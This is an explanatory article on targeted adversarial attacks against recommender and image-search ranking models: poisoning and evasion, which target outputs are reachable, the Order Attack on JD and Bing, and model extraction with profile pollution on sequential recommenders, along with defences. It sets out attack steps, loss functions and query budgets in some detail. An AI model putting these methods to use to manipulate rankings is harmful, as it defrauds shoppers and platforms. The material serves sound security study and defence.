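# How attackers choose target outputs in targeted adversarial attacks on recommender models

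## What an attacker can ask a recommender to output

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from a large catalogue of films, products, songs or news stories. It learns from records of what people have rated, clicked or bought. A place among the recommended items is worth money, and some sellers and publishers try to get one by manipulating the system. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the system produce a particular output, such as a list with a certain lamp among the first ten products. An untargeted attacker only wants to make the recommendations worse. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) attribute untargeted attacks mostly to competitors of the platform and targeted ones to individual product vendors.

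The target output is the recommendation, ranking or text that the attacker wants the recommender to produce. Because of how recommenders compute their lists, almost anyone could produce some targets with a few clicks, but no change to a user's history can produce certain others.

### From scores to a short list

Most recommenders represent each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers learned from data. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies their vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the dot product. In matrix factorization, the simplest model of this kind, training adjusts the user and item vectors until their dot products are close to the ratings people gave. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) point out in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* that most newer models still score items with a dot product, even when a neural network computes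 the vectors, because computers can search millions of dot products quickly.

The system then sorts the items by score, usually leaves out those the user has already seen, and shows only the first K, so an item ranked K + 1 gets no more exposure than the last one. According to *Top-Personalized-K Recommendation* (2024), platforms tend to use the same K for every user, based on screen size, thumbnail dimensions and the cost of promotion.

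Suppose a catalogue has four items with the vectors A (1, 0), B (0, 1), C (0.4, 0.4) and D (−1, −1). For a user with the vector (1, 0.5), A scores 1, C scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, B scores 0.5 and D scores −1.5. If K is 2, this user sees A and C.

### Kinds of target output

Attackers most often try to change the exposure of a single item in the recommendation list, for as many users as possible. A promotion attack raises the item's exposure, and a demotion attack lowers it, perhaps to hurt a rival's product. Some attackers target only certain users. Others want a particular order, such as their own brand directly above a competitor's. If the recommender uses product photos, the target may be an image class, and the attacker alters a photo so that the image model mistakes the product for something else. If the recommender is built on a language model and writes its answers, the target can be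 a piece of text, such as a sentence that names a brand.

Targets also differ in where they come from. A custom-built target is one the attacker composes or picks for a purpose, whether or not the model ever produces it. The seller who wants her own lamp in first place has a custom-built target. A sampled target is drawn from real data, for example a random item from the catalogue or an item from the least popular tenth.

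In most published experiments, researchers sample the targets. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, used check-ins at about 14,000 venues from the location service Gowalla. They picked five venues at random for the attacker to promote, using five to make the measured effect larger and steadier. A real attacker is unlikely to choose venues at random, but researchers sample because they don't know which ones an attacker would want. The targets they get also depend on which venues are in the dataset. Tang and colleagues had first removed every venue with fewer than 15 check-ins, so they could not have picked a newly opened café, whose owner perhaps has the strongest motive to cheat.

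### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, such as a user's history or a product photograph, without changing the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data, typically through fake accounts, and waits for the operator to retrain the model. Tang and colleagues do not consider evasion because an attacker would have to break into other people's accounts to change their preferences, whereas anyone can open new accounts. This is a fair argument about user histories, but it is weaker for pictures and descriptions because sellers upload those themselves. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists several methods that use item images or text.

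Poisoning is a two-level problem. At the inner level, the recommender trains on a mix of real and fake data. At the outer level, the attacker adjusts the fake data so that the trained model scores the target above everything else for real users. Trying every possible set of fake clicks is infeasible, since there are 2^(fake users × items) of them. Tang and colleagues instead use gradient descent. They train a model, compute how a small change in each fake click would have altered the target's score, adjust the clicks accordingly and train again. The attacker can seldom practise on the real system, so these steps use a surrogate model, which the attacker trains locally to imitate the victim. The attacker then adds the fake accounts to the real system, hoping they work there too.

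An attacker's chance of getting the target output depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The taxonomy published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes this distinction for evasion attacks, and slides by its researcher Vassilev add a grey-box level for partial knowledge. Tang and colleagues object that earlier poisoning experiments used the same model as surrogate and victim. Such experiments show how much damage an attack could do in the worst case, but the attack may lose much of its effect when the victim is a different model. Attackers are also constrained by the cost of fake accounts and by the risk that the platform will notice them, which grows with each account.

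The two routes exploit different properties of a recommender. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines "reachability" as how far users can change their own recommendations by changing their own ratings, and "stability" as how little those recommendations change when hostile users change theirs. An attacker who tampers with a victim's history exploits high reachability, while one who uses fake accounts exploits low stability. In the paper's experiments, a standard matrix factorization model gave users more reachability and less stability than a deep recurrent network did, though a comparison of two models cannot establish that high reachability always comes with low stability.

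### How researchers measure success

Two measures recur in nearly every experiment. The hit ratio at K, or HR@K, is the share of users whose top K recommendations contain the target item. NDCG@K also takes the position into account. For a single item in place i, each user contributes log 2 / log(i + 1), as *From Implicit to Explicit feedback* (2021) sets out, and nothing if the item falls outside the first K; the final figure is the average over users. First place counts 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. (The general formula allows for several relevant items and divides by the best score possible, which for a single item is 1.)

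An attacker who wants sales would care how high the target ranks within the top ten, which affects NDCG@10 but not HR@10. If 50 of 1,000 users have the target in their top ten, HR@10 is 0.05 regardless of its position. NDCG@10 is 0.05 if the target is ranked first for all 50, but only about 0.014 if it is ranked tenth for all 50.

Both measures began as tests of accuracy. Researchers hide an item that the user really chose and check whether the recommender finds it. To evaluate an attack, they check for the target item instead, and both results are worth reporting together. On an artificial dataset of 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, Tang and colleagues raised HR@10 for the target to 0.568 while HR@10 for the hidden items hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. These conditions favored the attacker, since one account in ten was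 fake and the victim model was fully known. In the Gowalla experiment, Tang and colleagues counted a hit when any of the five sampled venues appeared in the top 50, so that result is not comparable with a hit ratio for one item in the top ten.

### Which targets the model can produce at all

A target output is reachable if some change the attacker can make would cause the model to produce it. In the four-item catalogue, suppose the attacker wants C ranked first and can change only the user's history. Changing the history moves the user's vector but not the item vectors.

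| User vector | A | B | C | D | Place of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 | second |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −2 | third |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | 2 | second |

No user vector can make C score higher than all the other items. The vector of C is a weighted average of the other three, with weights of about 0.467 for A, 0.467 for B and 0.067 for D. Dot products preserve averages, so for every user the score of C is the same weighted average of the scores of A, B and D. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of the other items always scores at least as high as C. The best C can get is a four-way tie at zero, for a user whose vector is (0, 0). An attacker who changes the user's history can therefore move C into the top two but not into first place.

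A target output that is possible in principle can still be beyond an attacker's budget. Suppose a victim's vector is (1, 1) and C ranks third for them. If the attacker lowers only the second number, C passes B only once that number drops below two thirds. If the attacker's whole budget of fake clicks lowers it only to 0.8, C still ranks below B and the attack fails.

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) worked out the general rule in *Recommendations and User Agency*. They studied whether part of a catalogue may be closed to users whatever they watch, but the same mathematics applies to an attacker. In their definition, a user can reach an item if some allowable change to the user's ratings makes the system recommend it. Their main result is that a system that shows one item at a time can recommend an item to somebody if and only if the item's vector is a corner of the convex hull of all item vectors.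 In two dimensions, the convex hull is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Here A, B and D are its corners, and C lies inside it.

The rule changes for models that add a constant to each item's score, for example because a film is well liked in general. An item inside the hull then stays unreachable only if its constant is no larger than the other items' constants averaged with the same weights. If C had a small positive constant and the other items had none, C would rank first for users near (0, 0), about whom the system knows almost nothing.

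Whether a particular user can reach the right spot depends partly on which of their ratings can change. Dean and colleagues split a user's history into fixed ratings, which anchor their vector, and changeable ratings, which move it in certain directions. If ratings could take any value, a user with as many changeable ratings as the vectors have entries could move their vector anywhere, provided the rated items differ enough from one another. For vectors of sixteen numbers, sixteen well-chosen ratings would be enough. Real ratings stop at five stars and come in steps, which limits where the vector can go.

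For longer lists, the exact calculation soon takes too much computation, so Dean and colleagues replace it with a quick test. They check whether the item makes the list of a hypothetical user whose vector equals the item's. An item that passes is reachable, but the test can miss reachable items. For example, C fails the test for a list of two because A and B each score 0.4 for the user (0.4, 0.4), while C scores only 0.32. Yet C is reachable, since it ranks second for the user (1, 0.5).

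They ran this test on models trained on MovieLens, which has about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. With vectors of 16 numbers, about 60 percent of the films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, the share was about 99 percent, even for the shortest lists. These figures are lower bounds because the test can miss reachable films, and some of the other 40 percent may be reachable from a user vector that nobody tried. The films that failed the test tended to be less popular.

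These limits apply only to an attacker who changes the user's vector while everything else stays fixed. Where the system computes item vectors from photographs or descriptions, the seller of C may be able to move C itself. At (0.6, 0.6), C lies outside the triangle of A, B and D, and it scores 1.2 for the user (1, 1), against 1 for A and B. An attacker who poisons the training data has even more freedom, because retraining moves every vector in the catalogue. C can also come first without any item vector moving if the system hides items a user has already seen. Once A is in the history of the user (1, 0.5), the system drops A from the list and C comes first.

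A redesign can remove this limit without changing any current prediction. In *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021) give each item vector one extra number, chosen so that all item vectors have the same length, and give every existing user a zero in that position. Predictions stay the same, but every item becomes a corner of the hull. In the four-item catalogue, A and B get an extra 1, D gets 0 and C gets about 1.3, so a user at (0, 0, 1) has C in first place. To reach that point, a user needs at least one more changeable rating than before. Two recommenders can therefore produce identical lists for all their present users but differ in which targets are reachable, and an attacker who has seen only those lists cannot tell which recommender is running.

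The same authors extend the idea to recommenders that usually show the top-scoring item but sometimes pick evenly among the rest. If a tenth of the recommendations are random picks, A can reach a probability of 90 percent in the small catalogue, and C gets about 3 percent. For such systems, the useful measure is the highest probability the attacker can give the target.

Large systems add another, earlier barrier, because a fast retrieval stage selects some candidates from the catalogue before a slower model, sometimes a language model, ranks them. The second model cannot recommend an item that the first stage did not pass on, however much information it has about the user, a limit that *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) formalises. On three Amazon datasets, retrieval passed on no relevant item for 92 to 98 percent of users. Those figures concern products that people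 wanted, so they do not give the odds for an attacker's product. That product must still get through the same stage, and text that sways the language model has no effect for users whose candidates do not include the product.

Targets that involve several items are more tightly constrained. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) shows that, for vectors of any fixed length, some collections of documents contain combinations that no query can return together as the top k. The geometry of the vectors also rules out some orderings of items.

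If the system has already shown an item or a whole list to a real user, an attacker knows without these calculations that the output is reachable, because that user's history produces it as long as the model stays the same. Dean and colleagues note that sampling can give a lower bound on reachability even for a model whose inner workings are hidden. However, the attacker may not be able to reproduce the history. It may run to hundreds of ratings, and an attacker who can add only five clicks to somebody else's account cannot copy it, because the victim's own ratings limit how far those clicks can move the vector. A product drawn at random from the catalogue may be unreachable, since the system may never have shown it to anyone. In the MovieLens model with 16 numbers, a random film had roughly a four in ten chance of failing the reachability test.

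## A product order dictated by the attacker

In an image search, a shopper uploads a photograph and the shop returns the products that look most like it. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed how an attacker can push chosen products towards a specified order by making changes to the photograph that are too small to notice. They call this the Order Attack.

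The victim is a product search engine that, unlike a personalised recommender, uses no history, so two people who upload the same photo get the same list. The case is still relevant to recommenders because both kinds of system rank items in much the same way. Here, a neural network turns the photo into a vector, and the search engine ranks products using this vector in place of a user vector. The attacker changes the photo's vector but not the product vectors, which makes this an evasion attack.

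These systems rank products by distance, nearest first, instead of by dot product. (The two rules give the same order if all vectors have the same length.) Under the distance rule, any single product can come first, because the query vector can be placed exactly on that product's vector. In the four-item catalogue, no query vector could put item C first. Some orders of several products are still impossible.

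### Who would want a different order

In a commercial example from Zhou and colleagues, product A is the best seller of its kind, and B and C are less popular rivals. The attacker sets up a website that seems to advertise A but shows altered photos of it. Clicking on one starts an image search that lists C first, then B, then A. C comes before B because C's maker paid the attacker more than B's did. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how the attacker gets shoppers to the website, which may be the harder part of the scheme, since anyone who searches with their own photo of A gets the ordinary list.

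The order C, B, A is a custom-built target. Earlier attacks on image search moved chosen products up or down the list as a group, without controlling their order within the group. The exact order can be worth money even when products move only a place or two. On the mobile version of Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, a page typically had four slots, and the first was a paid advertisement. A product that rose from fourth to third among the ordinary results therefore moved onto the first page.

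The experiments use a random order instead of one picked by a seller. The researchers draw a random photo from the test data, run the search, take the top 5, 10 or 25 results as the chosen products and put them in random order. They repeat this 10,000 times for each setting. The products come from the system's real output, but the system may never have produced that order for any photo, so the order may be unreachable.

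### Turning an order into a loss

An order of k products amounts to k(k − 1)/2 pairwise demands of the form "this one before that one". There are 10 such demands for 5 products, 45 for 10 and 300 for 25. For each pair in which product i should come before product j, the attacker computes

max(0, d(i) − d(j)),

where d is the distance from the photo's vector to the product's vector. A pair in the right order contributes zero, and a pair in the wrong order contributes the gap between the two distances. The sum over all pairs is the loss. Suppose A, B and C lie at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the attacker wants C, B, A. The pair C and B contributes 0.2, C and A contributes 0.3, and B and A contributes 0.1, so the loss is 0.6.

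A white-box attacker can compute how each pixel affects this loss. Zhou and colleagues move every pixel value one step in the direction that lowers the loss, trim any change that exceeds the allowed maximum, and repeat this 24 times. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the maximum change is 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, written as 2/255 to 16/255. The smallest changes are practically invisible, but a change of 16/255 is relatively easy to see.

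This loss compares the chosen products only with one another. The attacker could bring it to zero by moving the photo's vector to a distant spot where the five products are in the right order but thousands of other products are nearer. No shopper would ever scroll that far. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second term that penalises unrelated products for ranking above the chosen ones. A weight, ξ, sets the balance:

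total loss = order loss + ξ × visibility loss.

A black-box attacker has no gradients and often sees only the top N results, without their distances. Here the paper replaces the loss with a score called short-range ranking correlation. Each pair of chosen products scores +1 if both are visible and in the requested order, and −1 otherwise. The score is the average over all pairs. If one of five products drops out of the list and the other four are in the requested order, six pairs score +1 and four score −1, so the result is 0.2. The attacker submits slightly different versions of the photo and adjusts it towards those that score higher.

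When all the chosen products are visible, this score equals Kendall's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and the share of pairs in the requested order is (1 + correlation)/2. If the requested order is random, its expected correlation with the original list is 0, so on average half the pairs are already in the requested order before the attack.

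The score can't guide the search once all the chosen products have disappeared from the results, because every similar photo also scores −1. The search therefore has to start from the unaltered photo. Starting from random noise, a common choice in attacks on image classifiers, can leave the attacker without guidance from the outset.

### Orders that no photo can produce

Suppose three products lie on a straight line in the vector space, at positions 0, 1 and 2, and an attacker wants the first ranked highest, then the third, then the second. The photo's vector would have to lie below 0.5 along the line to be nearer to the first product than to the second, and above 1.5 to be nearer to the third than to the second, which is impossible. Moving the vector off the line does not help, because that adds the same amount to all three squared distances. The middle product can therefore never come last,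 so the photo can produce only four of the six possible orders.

Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, study how many different orders are possible when a set of points is ranked by distance from a location that can be anywhere. Evenly spaced points on a line allow the fewest orders, 2n − 2 for n points, so five products arranged this way allow 8 of the 120 conceivable orders. The paper cites a formula by Good and Tideman for the maximum, which is 46 for five points in a plane. In four or more dimensions, five points allow all 120 orders unless they line up in some special way.

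Image models use vectors with many more than four numbers, so geometry alone should seldom rule out an order of five products. The attacker is limited more by how far a slightly altered photo can move its vector. For personalised recommenders, Ohsaka and Togashi proved that dot-product models with low-dimensional vectors can represent only an exponentially small fraction of the rankings of a whole catalogue. This affects a seller who cares about five products much less than an attacker who wants to dictate the entire list.

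The attack also could not reorder products with identical similarity scores. On JD SnapShop, the image search of the Chinese retailer JD, queries for a machine-learning textbook and a graphics card each returned several products with tied scores.

Because of these limits, Zhou and colleagues report correlation instead of a success rate. A success rate would count an impossible order as a failed attack and treat an order with one wrong pair the same as an order with every pair wrong. With correlation, an attack that aims for an impossible order still gets credit for coming close. In the example on the line, putting the first product first and the third last satisfies two of the three demands.

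### How close the attack came

Zhou and colleagues used two collections of product pictures. Fashion-MNIST contains small, simple images of clothing, and Stanford Online Products contains ordinary photos of retail goods. The table gives the white-box results at the largest perturbation, 16/255. Ranks start at 0, so five products that stay in the top five have an average rank of 2.

| Chosen products | Fashion-MNIST: correlation | Pairs as requested | Average rank | Stanford: correlation | Pairs as requested | Average rank |
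|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.599 | 80% | 13.4 | 0.481 | 74% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.399 | 70% | 17.4 | 0.398 | 70% | 9.6 |
| 25 | 0.149 | 57% | 19.4 | 0.200 | 60% | 25.4 |

For 25 products, even an attacker with full knowledge of the model improved only slightly on the 50 percent that chance provides.

The visibility term explains much of this on the Stanford photos. The appendix of *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* reports that removing the term raised the correlation for five products from 0.481 to 0.975, but their average rank fell to about 2,400. A correlation of 0.975 means an average of one wrong pair in every eight trials, so at least seven in eight trials must have produced the complete order. Most random orders of five products were therefore reachable in that model, but only in a part of the list that no shopper sees. On the clothing images, removing the term raised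 the correlation for 25 products only from 0.149 to 0.189. It is unclear from the experiment whether those orders were impossible to produce with the permitted changes or whether 24 gradient steps were too few or too coarse to find a change that worked.

The headline figures also depend on the weight ξ, which the researchers set high enough to keep most average ranks below 25. At 4/255, lowering the weight for the Stanford photos from 1,000 to 100 would have raised the correlation for five products from 0.448 to 0.596, but worsened their average rank from 4.9 to 7.5. An attacker whose shoppers scroll through 50 results might well prefer the lower weight.

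In the black-box version, the attacker could submit 1,000 photos per attack and saw only the top 50 results. With SPSA, an optimizer that estimates gradients from the scores, the correlation for five products with a perturbation of 4/255 was 0.407 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.287 on the Stanford photos. The Stanford figure fell to 0.154 when the attacker saw only the top five results. Larger changes to the photo sometimes lowered the correlation, because the chosen products dropped out of the results the attacker could see. With another optimizer, NES, the Stanford correlation for five products in the top 50 fell from 0.283 at 4/255 to 0.152 at 16/255.

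Complete success was much rarer than readers might expect from these averages. In 1,000 black-box trials on each dataset, with five products and the top 50 visible, the attacker got the full order 106 times on Fashion-MNIST and 66 times on the Stanford photos. About 8 in 1,000 randomly chosen target orders would match the original list without an attack.

### Two commercial search engines

The researchers also attacked JD SnapShop and Microsoft's Bing Visual Search. JD allowed each user 500 queries a day, so they limited each attack to 100 queries and ran far fewer trials than in the laboratory. They changed each pixel by at most 1/255 for JD and 8/255 for Bing, which reacted less to faint changes. The mean correlations come from the published version of *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*.

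| Chosen products | JD: trials | JD: mean correlation | Bing: trials | Bing: mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 204 | 0.390 | 105 | 0.452 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.187 | 95 | 0.152 |
| 25 | 153 | 0.039 | 93 | 0.001 |

For five products on JD, about 70 percent of the pairs ended up in the requested order, a meaningful effect for an attacker who knew nothing about the model. For 25 products, the attack had almost no effect on either site. Individual results for five products on JD varied widely, with correlations from −0.6 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.373. Part of this variation may come from the random choice of target order, because random orders of five products vary about as much in how well they match the original list.

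An attacker cannot easily use a surrogate model to avoid querying the real system. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST with three types of network. Photos altered for one network reached correlations of 0.27 to 0.41 on that network, but between −0.014 and 0.020 on every other network. They failed even on a network of the same type that differed only in the random numbers used to start its training.

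Attacks with simpler targets seem to transfer better between models, so an attacker with a more detailed target seems to depend more on access to the victim model. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), an earlier paper by five of the same researchers, found that photos altered to raise or lower the rank of products did transfer. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports a similar pattern in image classification, using an attack that dictates the model's first k labels in order. With k = 1, more than 30 percent of the altered images also worked on another model. As k grew, this share dropped to around 10 percent, which the paper equates with chance, while success on the original model stayed above 95 percent.

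### Random orders and orders a seller would want

Using a random target order is a reasonable way to test the method across many cases, but a seller can learn little about her own chances from the average score. A random order requires the attack to reverse half of the pairs on average, while a seller who wants to pass the product directly above hers needs to reverse only one. If the list has five products, an attack that changes nothing already scores a correlation of 0.8 with her target order. At the other extreme, the order C, B, A in the paper's commercial example reverses every pair.

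Correlation also counts all pairs equally. Five products form ten pairs, and only four of those include the seller's own product. She may not care how her rivals rank against one another. If her product moves from last place to first while the other four end up in the reverse of the target order, the correlation is −0.2, even though she got what she wanted. Clicks also fall quickly down the list, so a change at the top is worth more than the same change further down.

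The experiments cover only products that the search already ranks near the top. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is representative, because an attack that can order the top k products can also order any selection from them. That argument applies only to products already in the top k. A seller whose product ranks 300th would first have to move it into the top k, and the reported correlations don't measure how hard that would be.

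The one order that the researchers picked by hand, for their main demonstration on JD, shows how much the choice can matter. They kept the original first product first in the target order and reversed the other four. The attack succeeded after 200 queries, in about 170 seconds. This order suited JD well because preliminary tests had found that changes of 1/255 seldom displaced the top product. In the demonstration, the top product's similarity score fell only from 0.713 to 0.696, while the scores of the other four ended within 0.02 of one another, close enough for small changes to reorder them. The attacker in the commercial example, however, wants to displace the best seller. Zhou and colleagues suggest changes of 2/255 for orders that displace the top product, but their measured trials on JD used 1/255. Since four out of five random orders put a different product first, many of those trials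 had targets that this setting seldom achieves.

No published study appears to compare the same attack on custom-built and sampled targets. The nearest parallel is in image classification, where the target is a label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes an average case, a best case and a worst case. In the average case, the researcher picks a wrong label at random. In the other two, the researcher tries every wrong label and reports the easiest or the hardest. For ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 labels, the paper tries only 100 random labels to save time.

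Later work on classifiers confirms that the choice of label affects the result. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that some target labels required much larger changes to the image than others. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) examined AutoAttack, a widely used test suite that targets only the nine wrong labels the model ranks as most likely. On some images all nine attempts failed, but an attack on a much lower-ranked label, such as the 18th or 52nd, succeeded. A researcher who tried only the top nine would have called the model robust on those images.

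None of these papers studies product orders, which, unlike labels, can be partly right. The same kind of test would still be easy to run, because five products have only 120 orders. A researcher could try all of them on a sample of photos and report the easiest, the average and the hardest, along with the few that a seller would pay for.

### Defences for ranking models

The Order Attack works by moving the photo's vector, so one defence is to make the vector move less. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* had proposed doing this by training the network on perturbed images, and Zhou and colleagues tested the Order Attack on models trained this way. The table shows the correlation for five products on the Stanford photos. In the black-box columns, the attacker sees the top 50 results.

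| Largest pixel change | White-box, no defence | White-box, defended | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.396 | 0.216 | 0.241 | 0.058 |
| 4/255 | 0.448 | 0.306 | 0.287 | 0.075 |
| 8/255 | 0.476 | 0.381 | 0.297 | 0.073 |
| 16/255 | 0.481 | 0.526 | 0.303 | 0.069 |

On the Stanford products, the defence removed most of the black-box effect for five products. It also helped against a white-box attacker when the changes were small, but at 16/255 the attack did better on the defended model than on the undefended one, whether it targeted 5, 10 or 25 products. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the defence lowered the white-box correlation for five products from 0.599 to 0.384 at that setting. The paper calls the defence "moderately effective" and does not explain the reversal. One possible reason is that a vector that moves less also keeps the chosen products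 near the top of the ranking, so the attacker is freer to work on their order. This fits the average rank of the five Stanford products, which was 3.2 on the defended model and 4.1 on the undefended one.

Limiting queries is a less demanding defense, but a weaker one. On Fashion-MNIST, cutting the attacker's budget from 10,000 queries to 100 only lowered the correlation between the intended and actual order of five products from 0.433 to 0.292. JD's limit of 500 queries a day slowed the researchers, who needed hundreds of trials, but a fraudulent website needs only one photo that works, and 200 queries were enough for the demonstration.

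Most later defences try to resist attacks on a single product's rank rather than on the order of several products. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) introduced a second training method, the anti-collapse triplet, which made models considerably more robust than the first method did. The paper lists long training times, worse results on ordinary images and insufficient robustness as open problems. For text search, *RobustMask* (2025) randomly masks parts of the text to provide certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that holds within stated limits.

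The loss of accuracy on unaltered images would probably deter a shop most from using a ranking defence. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) report in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* that earlier ranking defences made the first result correct about 15 to 26 percentage points less often on two datasets, one of them Stanford Online Products. Their own method is for systems that recognise where a photo was taken, such as those in mobile robots. It fine-tunes a trained model to keep working on clean images, to rank a correct match above the nearest wrong ones when the query is perturbed, and to place the perturbed query close to where the original model placed the clean one.

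Kira and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of at most five points on clean validation images. Within that limit, the share of correct first results under attack rose from zero to 47.3 percent on one model and 55.3 percent on another. Ordinary adversarial training produced no usable model within that limit. But on clean test images that differed strongly from the training data, the loss reached 24 points.

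Their attacker only tries to push the correct match out of first place. Swapping two products with nearly equal scores takes a much smaller movement of the query vector, so a model that resists their attack could still be open to the Order Attack.

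## Popular and rare items as targets in sequential recommenders

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next item from the order of the previous ones, so someone who has just watched the first two films of a trilogy will probably be shown the third. Because these models respond to recent clicks, an attacker may be able to change a user's recommendations by adding a few clicks to their history. Yue, He and colleagues (2021) tried this with targets of different popularity in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*. The attack promoted popular items on every model they tested, but it sometimes had no effect on rare items.

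The researchers sorted each catalogue by how often items appear in the data, then sampled targets from the top 20 percent (the head), the bottom 20 percent (the tail) and the rest (the middle). They mention a set of 25 targets but don't explain how they picked them within each group. Their overall averages are consistent with five head, fifteen middle and five tail items. A seller choosing between methods would care most about the tail results, since best sellers already get plenty of exposure.

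### Copying a recommender from its lists

The attacker begins with model extraction, training a surrogate on the victim model's outputs. The attacker can submit a history and get back a ranked list of 100 items, but has no training data or popularity figures and can't see the victim's scores. The attacker also needs to know the catalogue to write histories that the system accepts, and in the main setting knows the victim's neural network architecture. The three victims were NARM, a recurrent network; SASRec, a transformer that processes a history in one direction; and BERT4Rec, a transformer that processes it in both directions and is trained to predict hidden items.

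Yue and colleagues generate training data by building synthetic histories from the victim model's own recommendations. They submit one random item, sample the next from the 100 items the model returns, submit the two together, sample a third, and continue up to 200 items for films or 50 for games and beauty products. Submitting histories of random items would be simpler, but real people don't click at random. The synthetic histories resemble real ones because the victim model was trained on real histories.

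The surrogate then has to reproduce the lists. It gives each item a score s, and its training loss has two parts:

order loss = average of max(0, s(i + 1) − s(i) + λ₁)

membership loss = average of max(0, s(random item) − s(i) + λ₂)

Here i is a position in the victim's list, and λ₁ and λ₂ are margins. The first part penalises the surrogate if an item scores too close to, or above, the item the victim placed just before it. The second penalises it if a randomly drawn item scores too close to, or above, the list item it is paired with. Suppose the victim returns A, B, C, the surrogate scores them 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0, and both margins are 0.5. B should score at least 0.5 less than A but scores 0.4 more, which gives a penalty of 0.9. C scores far enough below B to add no penalty, so the order loss, averaged over the two pairs, is 0.45. If the random items paired with A, B and C score 0, 0.5 and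 0.9, only the last is too close, and the membership loss is 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

With 5,000 synthetic histories, a NARM surrogate shared on average 7.5 of its top ten films with a NARM victim on MovieLens-1M, compared with 6.1 for random histories. On Amazon Beauty, a BERT4Rec surrogate shared only 2.9 of ten products with its victim, compared with 0.4 for random histories. But random histories produced the closer copy of NARM on Beauty. Knowing the victim's architecture also seems less important than one might expect, since NARM surrogates still shared about six of ten items with their victims on average when the researchers mixed architectures, more than the other two types did.

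Yue and colleagues count each history as one query, so their figure of 5,000 understates how many requests the attacker makes. A history grows one item at a time and the victim model returns a list of recommendations at every step, so 5,000 histories of 200 films require about a million lists. A daily limit of 500 queries, like the one on JD's image search, would make this very slow from a single account.

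### Adding items to one person's history

Once the attacker has a surrogate model, they can plan the second stage, profile pollution, which adds items to the end of a user's history so that the target ranks higher in that user's next list. This is an evasion attack because it leaves the victim model unchanged. Yue and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and write to the user's history, for example through malware on the user's device, and do not study how the attacker gains this access.

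The attacker picks each added item in four steps:

1. Put the target at the end of the history as a placeholder and run the history through the surrogate.
2. Compute how the placeholder's vector would have to change to make the target a more likely next item, and move it one step in that direction.
3. Find the ten real items whose vectors point most nearly the same way as the new vector, since the new vector itself seldom belongs to any item.
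4. Try each of the ten on the surrogate and keep the one that gives the target the highest score.

The researchers added ten items to film histories, which average 166 items, and two to game and beauty-product histories, which average 13 and 9. They did this separately for each user, so a high score means that the attack works on most people whose accounts the attacker has already accessed. A seller who wants general exposure would have to access a great many accounts.

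The search can also add the target itself, as long as the target doesn't appear twice in a row. In one example from a later paper, this method added eleven films to a user's history, and three of them were the target. A system that hides items the user has already seen would remove the target from the list after these clicks, so the attack would have to rely on the other items it adds.

### Results for head, middle and tail items

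The table shows NDCG@10 for the target before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Model | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | NARM | 0.202 → 0.987 | 0.037 → 0.902 | 0.005 → 0.701 |
| MovieLens-1M | SASRec | 0.217 → 0.981 | 0.034 → 0.876 | 0.008 → 0.760 |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.201 → 0.968 | 0.036 → 0.901 | 0.009 → 0.760 |
| Steam | NARM | 0.313 → 0.850 | 0.012 → 0.341 | 0.000 → 0.017 |
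| Steam | SASRec | 0.327 → 0.745 | 0.012 → 0.585 | 0.000 → 0.160 |
| Steam | BERT4Rec | 0.311 → 0.714 | 0.009 → 0.152 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Beauty | NARM | 0.261 → 0.650 | 0.023 → 0.106 | 0.002 → 0.001 |
| Beauty | SASRec | 0.246 → 0.825 | 0.030 → 0.556 | 0.009 → 0.557 |
| Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.260 → 0.521 | 0.027 → 0.105 | 0.002 → 0.010 |

Head items end up highest in all nine rows. Tail items do well on the film data, hardly move in most of the other rows, and reach 0.557 in one of them. An experimenter who had sampled only head items would have called all nine systems wide open. (With fake accounts, the same paper found the largest relative gains for tail items.)

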